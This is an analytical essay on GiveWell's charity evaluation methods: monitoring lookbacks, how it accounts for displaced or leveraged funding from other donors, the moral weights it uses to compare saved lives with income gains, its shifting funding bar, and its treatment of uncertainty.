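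Chlorine is unusually hard to monitor. Surveyors can see whether a net is hanging over a bed. Seasonal malaria medicine is harder to check because a distributor gives only the first of three daily doses. Parents give the other two at home, so surveyors depend partly on what parents report. Vitamin A is simpler because a child gets the whole dose at once, but surveyors still have to find a fair sample of children. New Incentives can check clinic records and photos to monitor vaccination.

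GiveWell's lookbacks also show that a forecast can be wrong even when monitoring is roughly right, and that results can be better than forecast. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) covers the first two grants below.

| Grant | Forecast | Later estimate | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria ($17 million) | 11x | 25x | Cost per child was about $20, not $40 |
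| Helen Keller Intl, Nigeria ($7.5 million) | 24x | 2x to 11x, depending on the state | Less vitamin A deficiency, and more children who would have got supplements anyway |
| Dispensers, three countries ($64.7 million) | 7x | 5x, before the surveys in Uganda and Malawi | Fewer people used the chlorine |

GiveWell now estimates that the New Incentives grant averted about 7,900 deaths, up from a forecast of 4,300. The program grew from about 70,000 infants in 2020 to 1.5 million in 2023, which spread its fixed costs over more children, and Nigeria's currency fell, so each dollar bought more. Monitoring also revealed repeat enrollments, which let families collect the money twice. GiveWell estimates that these rose from 5% of the total in 2020 to about 11% in 2023. New Incentives has responded by comparing photos and looking for the scar that one of the vaccines leaves. Ignoring the repeats entirely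 would make the estimated cost per child about 11% too low, a small error compared with the halving of costs.

Helen Keller Intl delivered about 11 million vitamin A supplements in the first two years of its grant, as GiveWell had expected. But GiveWell now thinks they will prevent about 450 deaths instead of 2,200. It had assumed that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, and a newer survey led it to use 14%. It had also guessed that 5% of children would get supplements without the program, and now puts this at about 45%. According to GiveWell, changes in deficiency and disease lowered the estimate by about 60%, and the higher share of children who would get supplements anyway lowered it by about 40%. Applying both reductions to the original 24x gives about 6x, which is also GiveWell's average for the five states. A survey before the program started could have caught the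 mistaken 5% guess, and GiveWell says it missed the chance to pay for one in at least three of the states.

The number of supplements is also open to doubt. Helen Keller Intl measured coverage as high as 96% in its surveys in the Nigerian states, but distributors knew in advance which rounds surveyors would check, and in several countries the results differed from those of national household surveys. Helen Keller Intl has since sent independent monitors back to a tenth of the areas in some surveys. In Mali in 2024, the monitors counted 1,165 households where the main team had counted 1,048.

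GiveWell looked back at a 2023 grant for mosquito nets in the DRC. It had expected the campaigns to cut child deaths by about 25%, and its analysis of survey data found an effect close to that. Interviewers it sent to provinces where campaigns had run into trouble heard about fraud, favoritism and people making rafts out of nets. GiveWell had allowed for some waste in its model. Estimating the effect on deaths is a stronger check than counting nets, because it reflects how people used them.

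These cases don't give a failure rate for GiveWell's monitoring data. GiveWell chose its first lookbacks partly to inform upcoming decisions, and it examined the dispensers much more closely than New Incentives, where it relied mostly on the charity's own data. It planned to hire an outside firm to examine New Incentives' monitoring in 2025. That year, GiveWell paid $200,154 for the last round of a survey of how long nets last in Cameroon, and $168,509 for interviews about Helen Keller Intl's program in Nigeria.

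## What other funders would have done

To estimate the difference a grant makes, GiveWell has to guess what other funders would have done without it. If the Global Fund would otherwise have bought the same nets, the children who slept under them would have been just as safe without GiveWell's grant, and the grant in effect paid for whatever the Global Fund did with the money it saved. Even perfect monitoring wouldn't remove the need to guess, because it could only count the children who slept under the nets GiveWell paid for.

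### Room for more funding, leverage and funging

A charity has room for more funding if extra donations would let it do something useful that it couldn't do otherwise. A charity that can deliver a million nets this year but has only enough money for 800,000 could use funding for 200,000 more. GiveWell used to look mainly at whether the Against Malaria Foundation could spend more money. By 2016 it was also asking whether somebody else would have paid for the nets, as its *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?* explains.

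Leverage means drawing other funders' money into a program. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical $20 million program to treat parasitic worms. Once GiveWell agrees to support it, a drug company donates $3 million worth of medicine that it would otherwise have kept.

Funging, from "fungible", is the opposite effect. Suppose GiveWell gives $10 million to a vaccination program that the government would have paid for anyway. The government can now spend that $10 million on its next priority, which is probably less useful than the vaccinations. GiveWell has in effect paid for that priority instead.

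### Three ways to count a government's money

In 2018, GiveWell used a hypothetical case to compare three ways of accounting for other funders' spending. A charity buys $5,000 of pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 on delivering them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that would have saved 250 lives.

| Method | When GiveWell used it | Calculation | Cost per life saved |
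|---|---|---|---|
| Count everybody's costs equally | 2011 | $10,000 ÷ 1,000 | $10 |
| Count the government's costs at half their value | 2014 to 2016 | $7,500 ÷ 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives the government would have saved | Since late 2017 | $5,000 ÷ (1,000 − 250) | about $6.67 |

GiveWell first chose to count all costs because this method was simple and hard to manipulate. But it gives $10 whatever the government would otherwise have done with its money, even if that money would have saved 2,000 people and the charity therefore caused a net loss of 1,000 lives. Counting all costs gives the same answer as the third method only when the government's money would do as much good per dollar elsewhere as in the program, which here means saving 500 lives.

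The second method uses a discount of half because the government's alternative is half as good per dollar as the pill program. In practice, GiveWell applied such discounts case by case. For example, it counted teachers' time spent handing out deworming tablets at half its value and ignored what drug companies spent on donated tablets. By the end of 2016, its model contained a handful of these adjustments, some included in the cost per treatment, where they were hard to find or check. GiveWell wanted to treat all charities openly and in the same way. It also thought that the third method best reflected the difference a charity makes.

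The change mattered most for deworming, where other funders cover much of the cost. Governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs of programs supported by the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative. With the third method, that charity looked twice as cost-effective as it did when GiveWell counted all costs equally. If those contributions had no alternative use, it would have looked 2.5 times as cost-effective. The Against Malaria Foundation looked 20% less cost-effective, because GiveWell thought it was displacing some money from other funders.

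### The calculation for nets in Uganda

In its full report on nets, GiveWell cuts its estimate for Uganda by 32% to allow for displaced funding. It based this figure on its judgment that there was a 60% chance that nobody would have replaced its money, and a 40% chance that the Global Fund or the President's Malaria Initiative, a US government program, would have.

In the second scenario, the grant frees up the other funder's money. GiveWell estimates that this money would produce 0.015 units of value per dollar elsewhere, compared with 0.077 for nets in Uganda. The calculation is:

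share of value lost = chance that others would have paid × (1 − value of their money elsewhere ÷ value of the grant)

32% = 40% × (1 − 0.015 ÷ 0.077)

GiveWell's researchers gave a 50% chance that the true cut was between 14% and 58%. Changing only this input across that range moves the result for Uganda from 20x to 10x. If the whole range came from doubt about the other funders' intentions, it would correspond to a chance of replacement between about 18% and 73%.

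Leverage hardly matters in this case. For every $1 million the Against Malaria Foundation spends, the Ugandan government contributes about $47,000, mostly in staff time. GiveWell leaves this contribution out of the cost of a net, so the model already includes its benefits. GiveWell then subtracts the good those staff would have done in other work, so leverage appears in the spreadsheet as a loss of 0.2% of the total.

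GiveWell makes no such adjustments for GiveDirectly, the charity whose cash transfers long served as its benchmark. A critic of GiveWell's 2022 model thought this was inconsistent. GiveWell replied that governments don't pay any of GiveDirectly's costs, and that other funders are unlikely to give GiveDirectly more if GiveWell gives less.

### What displaced money does elsewhere

GiveWell's figure for the Global Fund, 4.6x, is a weighted average over the programs that might get the displaced money. GiveWell puts the Global Fund's HIV programs at 1.1x, its tuberculosis programs at 3.2x, and its other malaria programs in Uganda at between 0.5x and 13.6x. The weights are based on data about how the Global Fund reallocated money between 2017 and 2019. GiveWell doesn't have permission to publish those data, so outsiders can't check the weights.

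GiveWell guesses that 80% of the Ugandan government's displaced resources would go to health, 10% to education and 10% to social security. It estimates that government health programs save a young child's life for about $12,000 and an older person's for $30,000. Its figures for education and social security are mostly guesses about how those programs compare with cash. The average across the three categories is 0.005 units per dollar, or about 1.5x. In 2018, GiveWell's best guess for government spending was 0.75x.

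These values also depend on whose money the grant displaces. Gavi, the international vaccine fund, has usually managed to raise the money it needs. GiveWell therefore assumes that money displaced from Gavi goes back to Gavi's donors, mainly governments of rich countries. To value that money, GiveWell averaged the values of several kinds of US government spending, from 3x for maternal and child health aid to 0.03x for the federal budget as a whole, and added a small share for private donors. The result was 0.0070 units per dollar, less than half the 0.017 GiveWell had used before.

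How much this matters depends on how likely displacement is. GiveWell's estimate for Uganda works out at about 22.8x before the cut for displaced funding. The table shows what remains under different assumptions.

| Chance that others would have paid | Their money does 1.5x elsewhere | 4.6x elsewhere | 10x elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5x | 19.2x | 20.2x |
| 40% | 14.3x | 15.5x | 17.7x |
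| 80% | 5.8x | 8.2x | 12.6x |

If there is a 20% chance that other funders would have paid for the grant, a large error in GiveWell's estimate of the value of the displaced money barely changes the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness. At 80%, the same error moves the grant from just below the current bar of 6x to twice that, so the value of the money matters as much as the probability.

GiveWell sometimes displaces other funders' money on purpose. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which explains a $96 million grant from December 2024, describes such a plan for Chad. The Global Fund had committed to buying and delivering nets in eight provinces. GiveWell expected that once the Against Malaria Foundation was buying some nets, the Global Fund would buy fewer and spend the savings on delivery. The two organizations could then reach 16 provinces together. Treating the displaced money as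 wasted would badly understate what the grant does.

### Where the probabilities come from

GiveWell estimated a 40% chance that other funders would have replaced its money in Uganda. It noted that the Global Fund's grants to governments had risen by about 25% from one three-year cycle to the next, so more money was available to replace its own. It estimated the chance at 20% in Nigeria, which was shorter of malaria funding, and 60% in Togo, where the Global Fund's malaria budget had grown faster. Uganda seemed to fall between the two. For the December 2024 grant, GiveWell's researchers also spoke to national malaria programs and to staff at the big funders. They estimated 25% for Zambia but thought anything from 0% to 50% was plausible.

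Differences in these guesses can change where a lot of money goes. In 2024, GiveWell estimated that seasonal malaria medicine was about 30x in Sokoto, Nigeria, but only 11x in Togo. It put the chance that another funder would step in at 20% for Sokoto and 65% for Togo. Since the displaced money is worth 14% as much as the medicine, these chances cut the estimated value by 17% in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. That difference alone makes Sokoto look nearly twice as good.

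A reader asked GiveWell that year whether there was any evidence behind such numbers, and why it didn't give ranges. GiveWell replied that the numbers were necessarily subjective guesses. It said it had occasionally checked whether others funded programs it had turned down, and hoped to do so more often. It uses single numbers because it has to decide whether to make a grant, and it publishes ranges alongside them. Another reader asked whether GiveWell treated displaced money as wasted, and suggested that a malaria funder's next project might be almost as good as the one GiveWell had paid for. GiveWell answered with the values it uses for Gavi and the Global Fund.

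These replies are candid, but putting a range around a guess doesn't show that the middle of the range is right. The second reader's suggestion also has some merit, because GiveWell estimates the cost-effectiveness of some of the Global Fund's other malaria programs to be as high as 13.6x.

GiveWell's own past grants may have created the gaps it now fills. Some national malaria programs have subtracted the nets they expected from the Against Malaria Foundation before applying to the Global Fund. The Global Fund also considers expected money from other donors when it divides its budget between countries. GiveWell usually commits its money after that division, so any displacement would show up in the next cycle, when the country would seem to have a real shortage. To allow for this, GiveWell raised the chance of replacement by 10% to 20% in its 2023 model, an adjustment it called a very uncertain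 guess.

### Who can claim the result

Charities have an incentive to exaggerate leverage. In 2011, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative told GiveWell that it had free drugs from another charity, World Vision, so each dollar donated for delivery bought more than a dollar's worth of treatment. The Against Malaria Foundation paid for nets and left others to pay for shipping and distribution, so those funders could say their dollars came with free nets. GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* gives an extreme example in which 50 million donors each give $1 on condition that all the others do. Each donor could claim leverage of 50 million to one.

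GiveWell concluded that a high ratio of other funders' money to the donor's is a reason for suspicion. If another funder is already paying $9 of every $10, it would probably have paid the last dollar too, in which case the donor who supplies that dollar only saves the funder money. GiveWell guessed that a donor's true impact is greater when the other funder puts in much less than the donor does.

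GiveWell's later method makes such claims harder to inflate, since GiveWell has to say what the other funder would have done and what that was worth. But several funders can still claim the same lives. In the pill example, the charity gets credit for 750 lives. The program needed the government just as much, so if the charity's $5,000 would also have saved 250 lives elsewhere, the government can claim 750 by the same reasoning. The two claims add up to 1,500 lives, but the pills saved only 1,000. Each figure can be right for one funder's decision, but adding them would be a mistake.

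### After the 2025 aid cuts

In early 2025, the US government froze and then cut much of its foreign aid. It was the Global Fund's largest donor and ran the President's Malaria Initiative, so the two funders most likely to replace GiveWell's money for nets had less money themselves.

Two grants for the same campaign in Ituri, in the DRC, show the effect. In December 2024, GiveWell paid for the nets and put the chance of displacing another funder at 15%. When it paid $9.6 million for delivery in August 2025, it put that chance at 5%. The Global Fund had never planned to fund the Ituri campaign, and GiveWell had learned that the Fund was cutting its malaria budget for the DRC by $35 million, or 12%, and would probably have to drop campaigns in two provinces that it had meant to fund.

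On its own, this change would have raised the estimate by less than a tenth. But the estimate fell from 19x to 16x because GiveWell now expected more nets to go missing in an insecure province and fewer people to use them. In February 2026, the Global Fund's team for the DRC said it might be able to keep its original commitments after all. That weakens part of the reasoning behind the 5%, but it doesn't mean anybody would have paid for the nets in Ituri.

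The cuts should also raise the value of displaced money, because a funder that has just dropped good programs can do more with an extra dollar than one with money to spare. GiveWell's 4.6x figure for the Global Fund relied on data from 2017 to 2019, so it may be too low during the cuts.

GiveWell's funding bar did not rise sharply after the 2025 cuts to US global health aid, although many donors had expected it to because so many excellent programs would need money. GiveWell (2025) gave its reasons that December. Most US money for life-saving programs had come back during the year, and Congress had approved the same total for 2026, although it was unclear how much the government would spend. GiveWell also guessed that at most 5% to 10% of US global health aid had ever met its bar. Thailand, for instance, got about 20 times as much US malaria money per young child's death as Nigeria. GiveWell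 expected to spend around $50 million in 2025 in direct response to the cuts.

Some of GiveWell's most useful responses were guarantees. Charities that give out seasonal malaria medicine had to start planning before they knew whether US money would arrive. GiveWell paid a few hundred thousand dollars for planning in six countries and was prepared to pay for more if necessary. In several such cases, it never had to release all the money it had promised. A guarantee makes it less important to forecast what other funders will do, because GiveWell pays the full cost only if nobody else contributes.

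### Whether anybody has tested the forecasts

GiveWell published seven forecasts with the Ituri delivery grant, including forecasts of the start date and the final cost. None was about whether another funder would have paid, because nobody can observe that once GiveWell has paid. The best chance to test this comes when a funder considers a program and then decides not to fund it.

GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) looks at five such cases from 2012 and 2013.

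| Country | What happened after the Against Malaria Foundation didn't fund the nets |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Another major funder filled the gap within a couple of months |
| Senegal | The campaign took place about six months late |
| Sierra Leone | The campaign took place six to nine months late, during an Ebola outbreak |
| Togo | Nets came at least 18 months late, and areas with less malaria went without |
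| Cameroon | Others had agreed to pay, but the campaign was about three years late |

GiveWell concluded that the foundation was not mainly displacing funders who would otherwise have stepped in quickly. It acknowledged that whatever made the foundation walk away from these campaigns might also have deterred other funders. If so, a typical campaign would find a replacement funder sooner than these did. Five cases are too few to support any particular percentage.

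Still, in all five countries someone else eventually paid or agreed to pay for at least part of the campaign. A model in which other funders either replace the money or don't fits these cases badly, because the important question is often how long children wait for nets. GiveWell has modeled some grants this way. In December 2024, it estimated that its money would shorten the gap between net campaigns in ten Nigerian states from 48–55 months to about 40.

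There are few more recent tests. GiveWell's review of its 2023 net grant in the DRC found that campaigns reduced deaths, but this can't show who would have paid for them without the grant. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development*, in May 2024 GiveWell funded a study by the economist Justin Sandefur of why other funders pass over the programs it supports. GiveWell expected a report by February 2025. In April 2026, its staff said they had just received a draft.

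In Tanzania, GiveWell paid Results for Development to help the government keep clinics stocked with amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. To estimate what would have happened without the grant, GiveWell tracked other medicines that the grant didn't cover, including paracetamol and oral rehydration salts. Their availability also rose, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the grant made a difference. But the government had asked for help with amoxicillin because it already wanted more of it, so supplies of that drug might have grown faster than the others even without the grant.

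## Comparing saved lives with higher incomes

GiveWell also has to decide how much a saved life is worth compared with a higher income. Unlike the question of what another funder would have done, which has a factual answer even if nobody can observe it, this is a value judgment that monitoring can't settle. According to GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, a $10,000 donation might very roughly double the consumption of 15 very poor people for a year, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Anyone who picks one of these has ranked them, at least implicitly, and GiveWell puts numbers on its ranking so that others can dispute it.

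### The weights at work

GiveWell (2025) lists these moral weights:

| Outcome | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
| Averting a year of full disability | 2.3 |
| Averting the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Averting the death of a child aged one to four | 127 |
| Averting the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Averting the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |
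| Averting the death of somebody over 80 | 12 |

The 116 in the net model is an average over the ages at which young children die of malaria.

For changes in consumption other than a doubling, GiveWell uses a logarithm:

units per year = log₂(consumption afterwards ÷ consumption before)

An extra $1,000 a year is therefore worth 1 unit to someone living on $1,000, but only 0.58 units to someone living on $2,000.

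Suppose one program prevents the deaths of 100 one-year-olds and another corrects clubfoot in both feet for 100 children. The first produces 100 × 127 = 12,700 units. GiveWell rates the severity of clubfoot in both feet at 0.237, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). If the benefit lasts 50 years, the second program produces 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. Preventing one death thus counts as much as correcting clubfoot in about 4.7 children.

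At the rough prices above, $10,000 buys 254 units through the malaria program and 218 through clubfoot treatment, leaving out side benefits such as higher income later. These totals are close enough that a small change in the weights can reverse their order. In 2019, GiveWell valued preventing a year of full disability at 3.3 units instead of the 2.3 used here, according to GiveWell (2020). With that weight, clubfoot treatment would produce 313 units, compared with 254 for the malaria program.

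### Staff, survey respondents and donors

In 2008 GiveWell hoped to leave such judgments to its donors. By 2017 it was asking all its staff for their own weights and using the median. Some staff considered life expectancy or grief, and others considered when a child becomes fully a person. In early 2019 this process assigned 48 units to preventing a child's death and 85 to preventing an adult's. But the medians could change a lot when staff joined or left, and the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help.

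GiveWell therefore paid the research organization IDinsight to survey about 1,820 people living in extreme poverty in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) describes two main methods. In one, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years and a vaccine that would lower this to 15, then asked people how much they would pay for the vaccine. The average answer for a child under five was $204. Dividing that by the reduction in risk, 0.005, gives about $40,800 per life, which IDinsight treated as enough to double the consumption of 143 people for a year. In the other method, people chose between two programs for their community, one that saved more lives and one that gave $1,000 to more families.

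| Source | Child under five | Older person |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| What people would pay for a vaccine | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between programs | 318 | 167 |

In the second method, 38% of people always chose the program that saved more children's lives, no matter how much cash the other program offered, up to $10 million. Some said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money. Another 8% always chose the cash. The figure of 318 depends heavily on how one handles the answers of people who refused to trade.

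The vaccine question has a different weakness, which is that it depends on people understanding small risks. Only about 34% of people could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk, which is worse than a coin toss. IDinsight tried to screen out those who didn't understand, and used answers from about 62% of the sample. But in an earlier pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective. If the same pattern held in the main survey, asking about a risk reduction 30 times as large would have cut the weight for a child from 143 to about 10.

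GiveWell said it didn't really trust the answers as a coherent picture of what people wanted. It still moved a long way toward them, setting the value of averting a death at 100 for both children and adults. *Estimating moral weights* (2020), by the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies how to make people happier, describes the 100 as based on the staff's figure of 47 and an IDinsight estimate of 230.

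In 2020 GiveWell asked about 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages, but not how they compared deaths with income. Its current age weights are based 60% on the donors' answers, 10% on the views of one staff member who was close to the median, and 30% on the years of life lost at each age. GiveWell used years of life lost partly as a substitute for the African survey, whose detailed results were too erratic to use directly. For example, respondents had seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds. The overall ratio of about 100 to 1 between averting a death and doubling consumption did not change.

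GiveWell calls the result unsatisfactory and says it lacks a clear rationale, but it is roughly in line with the values other institutions use. In 2017 GiveWell calculated that other institutions' values implied about 93 units for a young child's death and 75 for an older person's. GiveWell now uses 116 and 73 for malaria. Coefficient Giving puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, according to its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). The agreement is limited support, because governments' figures often rely on research in rich countries.

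### The surveys of 2025

In January 2025 GiveWell gave IDinsight $299,083 to review newer research and test better survey questions. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell forecast a 5% chance that the review would change its ratio of 116 to 1 by more than half, and a 15% chance that a full new survey would do so if GiveWell funded one.

In pilots in Kenya and India, IDinsight's interviewers asked people to explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and tried rewards meant to encourage honest answers. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of the techniques for reducing bias made the answers more consistent than in 2019. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh saving one more child's life. Many people also refused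 to trade cash against treating children's anemia, and nearly everyone refused to trade it against a young woman's access to contraception. IDinsight recommended returning to the 2019 vaccine question for comparing deaths with income.

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that the similar results in Kenya should raise confidence in that method. The similarity does make it less likely that the 2019 answers reflected confusion. But people who wanted to seem caring to an interviewer in 2019 would presumably want the same in 2025, so similar results can't rule out that bias.

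IDinsight says GiveWell is preparing to collect more data on these preferences. GiveWell does not seem to have revised its weights in the meantime. Its *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025*, published in May 2026, still gives the standard ratio as 100 to 1.

### Measuring life satisfaction instead

The Happier Lives Institute thinks it may be a mistake to ask people what they would choose. To answer, they have to predict how they would feel in a situation they have never been in, and psychologists have found that people do this badly. They can say how they feel now much more easily. The institute therefore proposes a unit called the WELLBY, equal to one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year.

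Its researchers estimated the value of extra consumption from trials of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, in which recipients rated their satisfaction 7 to 34 months later. They estimated the value of averting a young child's death by adding the satisfaction the child would have had to the grief the family would be spared. This gave a ratio of 154 to 1.

Their first calculation assumed deprivationism, the view that a death is as bad as all the satisfaction it takes away. They then repeated it using the time-relative interest account, which counts those future years for less if the person has only a weak psychological connection to their future self, as a small child does. With the same satisfaction data, this gave a ratio of 33 to 1.

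The scale also has no agreed point at which life is no better than not existing. Saving someone who would live another 60 years at a satisfaction of 4.5 is worth 270 WELLBYs if that point is 0, but only 150 if it is 2. The institute listed this among its main uncertainties and presented its ratios as a demonstration of the method, not as numbers GiveWell should adopt.

GiveWell responded in 2023 by using the method to compare nets with StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy. It estimated that $1,000 bought 70 WELLBYs through nets and 17 through StrongMinds. It concluded that StrongMinds was less cost-effective than its Top Charities, though it thinks life satisfaction deserves more study.

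The large gap between nets and StrongMinds could depend on the view of death. If all 70 WELLBYs for nets came from saved lives on the deprivationist view, multiplying them by 33/154 would leave 15, slightly fewer than for StrongMinds. This calculation is crude because nets have other benefits too, but it suggests that changing the unit would not settle the hardest question, which is how bad death is.

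### What a better survey could settle

Surveys can measure how satisfied people are, how long grief lasts, and whether people understand a question about risk. Better surveys might explain why one method gave 143 and another 318. But a larger sample won't settle how GiveWell should treat someone who refuses to trade a life for $10 million. GiveWell can take the refusal literally, cap the implied value at some high number, or leave that person out. It has argued that such answers don't help it divide up money, and that governments in poor countries would have to act very differently if the answers were right. That may be a good reason to set the answers aside, but doing so overrules the respondents on a moral question.

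GiveWell also has to choose whose answers to use. Its staff used to value adults' lives above young children's, while the people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana did the opposite. Whether to defer to the people surveyed depends partly on what one thinks a good life is. Their preferences nearly settle the question if a good life means getting what one wants, but if it is something more objective, their preferences are only evidence, though probably good evidence about what extra money does for a poor family.

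### Why cash no longer defines the benchmark

Until 2024 GiveWell still subtracted 5% for the harm that GiveDirectly's transfers might do to neighbors. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues found that neighbors gained instead, in a large randomized trial in Kenya. GiveDirectly had put so much money into the area that it amounted to more than 15% of the local economy. Recipients spent it at local businesses, whose owners spent it again, and each dollar led to about $2.50 of economic activity with hardly any rise in prices. (One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.)

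GiveWell then re-evaluated the program and concluded that it was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) breaks down the benefits of $1 million in Rwanda as follows:

| Benefit | Units of value | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Higher consumption for recipients | 5,736 | 1.7x |
| Higher consumption for people nearby | 3,630 | 1.1x |
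| Fewer child deaths | 837 | 0.2x |
| Other effects | 818 | 0.2x |
| Total | 11,021 | 3.3x |

GiveDirectly attributes almost half of the increase to effects on neighbors. GiveWell had also come to think that recipients outside Kenya were poorer and that their gains lasted longer than it had assumed.

GiveWell discounted the Kenyan result by 40% for doubts about the study and by another 20% to 30% for differences between places. Taken at face value, the result would have raised the estimate to between 4x and 6x. GiveWell expects smaller effects in remote villages where everybody gets a transfer, while GiveDirectly points out that the study's researchers predict larger effects in remote areas. GiveWell is helping to pay for a trial in Malawi that should provide evidence on this disagreement. It also had a consultant go through the Kenyan data, and the finding held up.

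The re-evaluation put GiveDirectly's program well above 1x on a scale that defined it as 1x. If GiveWell had kept that definition and updated the benchmark, a 15x program would have become a 4x or 5x program while doing just as much good. In November 2025, GiveWell instead tied the benchmark to a living standard of $2.15 a day, partly because this kept the benchmark's value nearly the same. The benchmark is now a unit of measurement rather than a program that donors can fund, and a 10x program is only about three times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's.

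### How much depends on the ratio

GiveWell has worked out what would happen if it doubled the value of consumption. An income program would look twice as good. A life-saving program would gain about 20%, because healthier children also tend to earn more as adults. Programs at 6x and 10x would then both reach 12x. (This holds the benchmark fixed. Since the benchmark is itself a gain in consumption, one could equally say that the income program stays at 6x and the life-saving program falls to 6x.)

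The ratio matters less for choosing between nets and GiveDirectly. GiveWell attributed 32% of its 15.5x estimate for nets in Uganda, or about 5x, to higher income later. GiveDirectly's program totals 3x or 4x, so if the estimate of later income is right, even a donor who cared only about income should prefer the nets. Without that income, nets would be at about 10.5x, and cash would match them only if one valued consumption roughly three and a half times as highly as GiveWell does. The Happier Lives Institute's lower ratio, 33 to 1, implies about that valuation.

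Programs nearer the funding bar are more sensitive to the weights. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, said in a June 2025 GiveWell podcast that the weights are "very much not true in an objective sense." That September, GiveWell (2025) announced a lower threshold for programs that raise incomes, based on treating a saved life as worth about 50 doublings of consumption instead of 100. It planned to spend up to $10 million on such programs in the first year. GiveWell wanted to make some grants that fit the views of those donors and staff who value income more highly than its standard weights imply, but it hasn't concluded that 50 is the right number.

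GiveDirectly's standard program still falls short of this threshold, which was 6x in November 2025. That month, GiveWell gave $4.6 million to test three variations of the program, which it estimated at 4x to 6x. One variation, in Malawi, gives grants to local businesses before households get their cash, so that shops can stock up.

### Why the bar keeps falling

GiveWell's general funding bar has moved for reasons unrelated to the weights. GiveWell tries to set the bar at a level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it, so it lowers the bar when it expects more donations. In October 2024 it considered GiveDirectly's program 30% to 40% as cost-effective as the last grants it would fund, which implies a bar of about 10x. It used 8x for some grants that December and gave 8x as its general bar in November 2025. By May 2026 the bar was 6x, and GiveWell estimated that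 the latest cut might add about $90 million in grants that year.

GiveWell had not foreseen this. When it modeled the value of a study of reading glasses, it gave a 50% weight to a future bar of 10x, 35% to 12x, 15% to 8x, and no weight to anything lower.

A program that only prevents young children's deaths from malaria could cost up to about $3,900 per death prevented under a 10x bar, $4,800 under 8x and $6,400 under 6x. If the general bar were 6x, the threshold for income programs ought to fall to 3.6x, because by GiveWell's own arithmetic 6x for an income program is equivalent to 10x for a life-saving one. GiveDirectly's standard program is already at about 3.6x. But GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, recorded in late May 2026, still put the program below the threshold, so GiveWell had apparently not lowered the threshold for income programs in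 this way.

GiveWell's bar may fall further. Coefficient Giving has halved its own bar for global health, to a level it considers roughly equal to 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, and wants the two bars to converge (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At 4.5x, GiveWell could pay up to about $8,600 to prevent the same death.

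## Single best guesses and ranges of uncertainty

The short Uganda table puts a net campaign at 18x, three times GiveWell's funding bar of 6x, but it also gives a range. GiveWell thought there was a one in four chance that the true figure was below 7x, and the same chance that it was above 27x. GiveWell had published such ranges only occasionally before that table came out in December 2023, and it still planned to base decisions on the single best guess. Several critics have argued that this practice leads GiveWell to overrate uncertain programs.

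### Averages and simulations

GiveWell tries to do as much good as possible on average, so in theory each input should be a mean, the average of all its possible values weighted by how likely they are. The spreadsheet then multiplies and divides these means. The result can differ from the average over all the ways the program could turn out.

Suppose malaria kills either 4 or 8 of every 1,000 children, with equal chances, and nets prevent either 40% or 60% of those deaths. The means are 6 deaths and 50%, and multiplying them gives 3 deaths averted. If the two inputs are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes (1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.8 deaths averted), and they also average 3. But if nets work better wherever malaria kills more, only 1.6 and 4.8 are possible, and the average is 3.2. If nets work worse there, it is 2.8. In general:

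mean of (A × B) = (mean of A × mean of B) + covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much two inputs rise and fall together. It is zero when they are independent and 0.2 or −0.2 in the other two cases.

Dividing by the mean of an input can give the wrong average result, even when only that input is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to cost $18 or $30 to reach a child. Dividing $1,000 by the mean cost of $24 gives 41.7 children. But the money will reach either 55.6 or 33.3 children, an average of 44.4, which is 7% more.

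Entering the median (the middle value) instead of the mean can cause a bigger error, and *Why does GiveWell not provide lower and upper estimates* calls this mistake common. If an input is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 6, its median is 2 and its mean is 3. Multiplying three such inputs gives 8 with the medians and 27 with the means.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a researcher describes how likely each value of each input is. A computer then draws one value per input at random, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution with a mean and percentiles. This solves the division problem, but it accounts for links between inputs only if the researcher specifies them.

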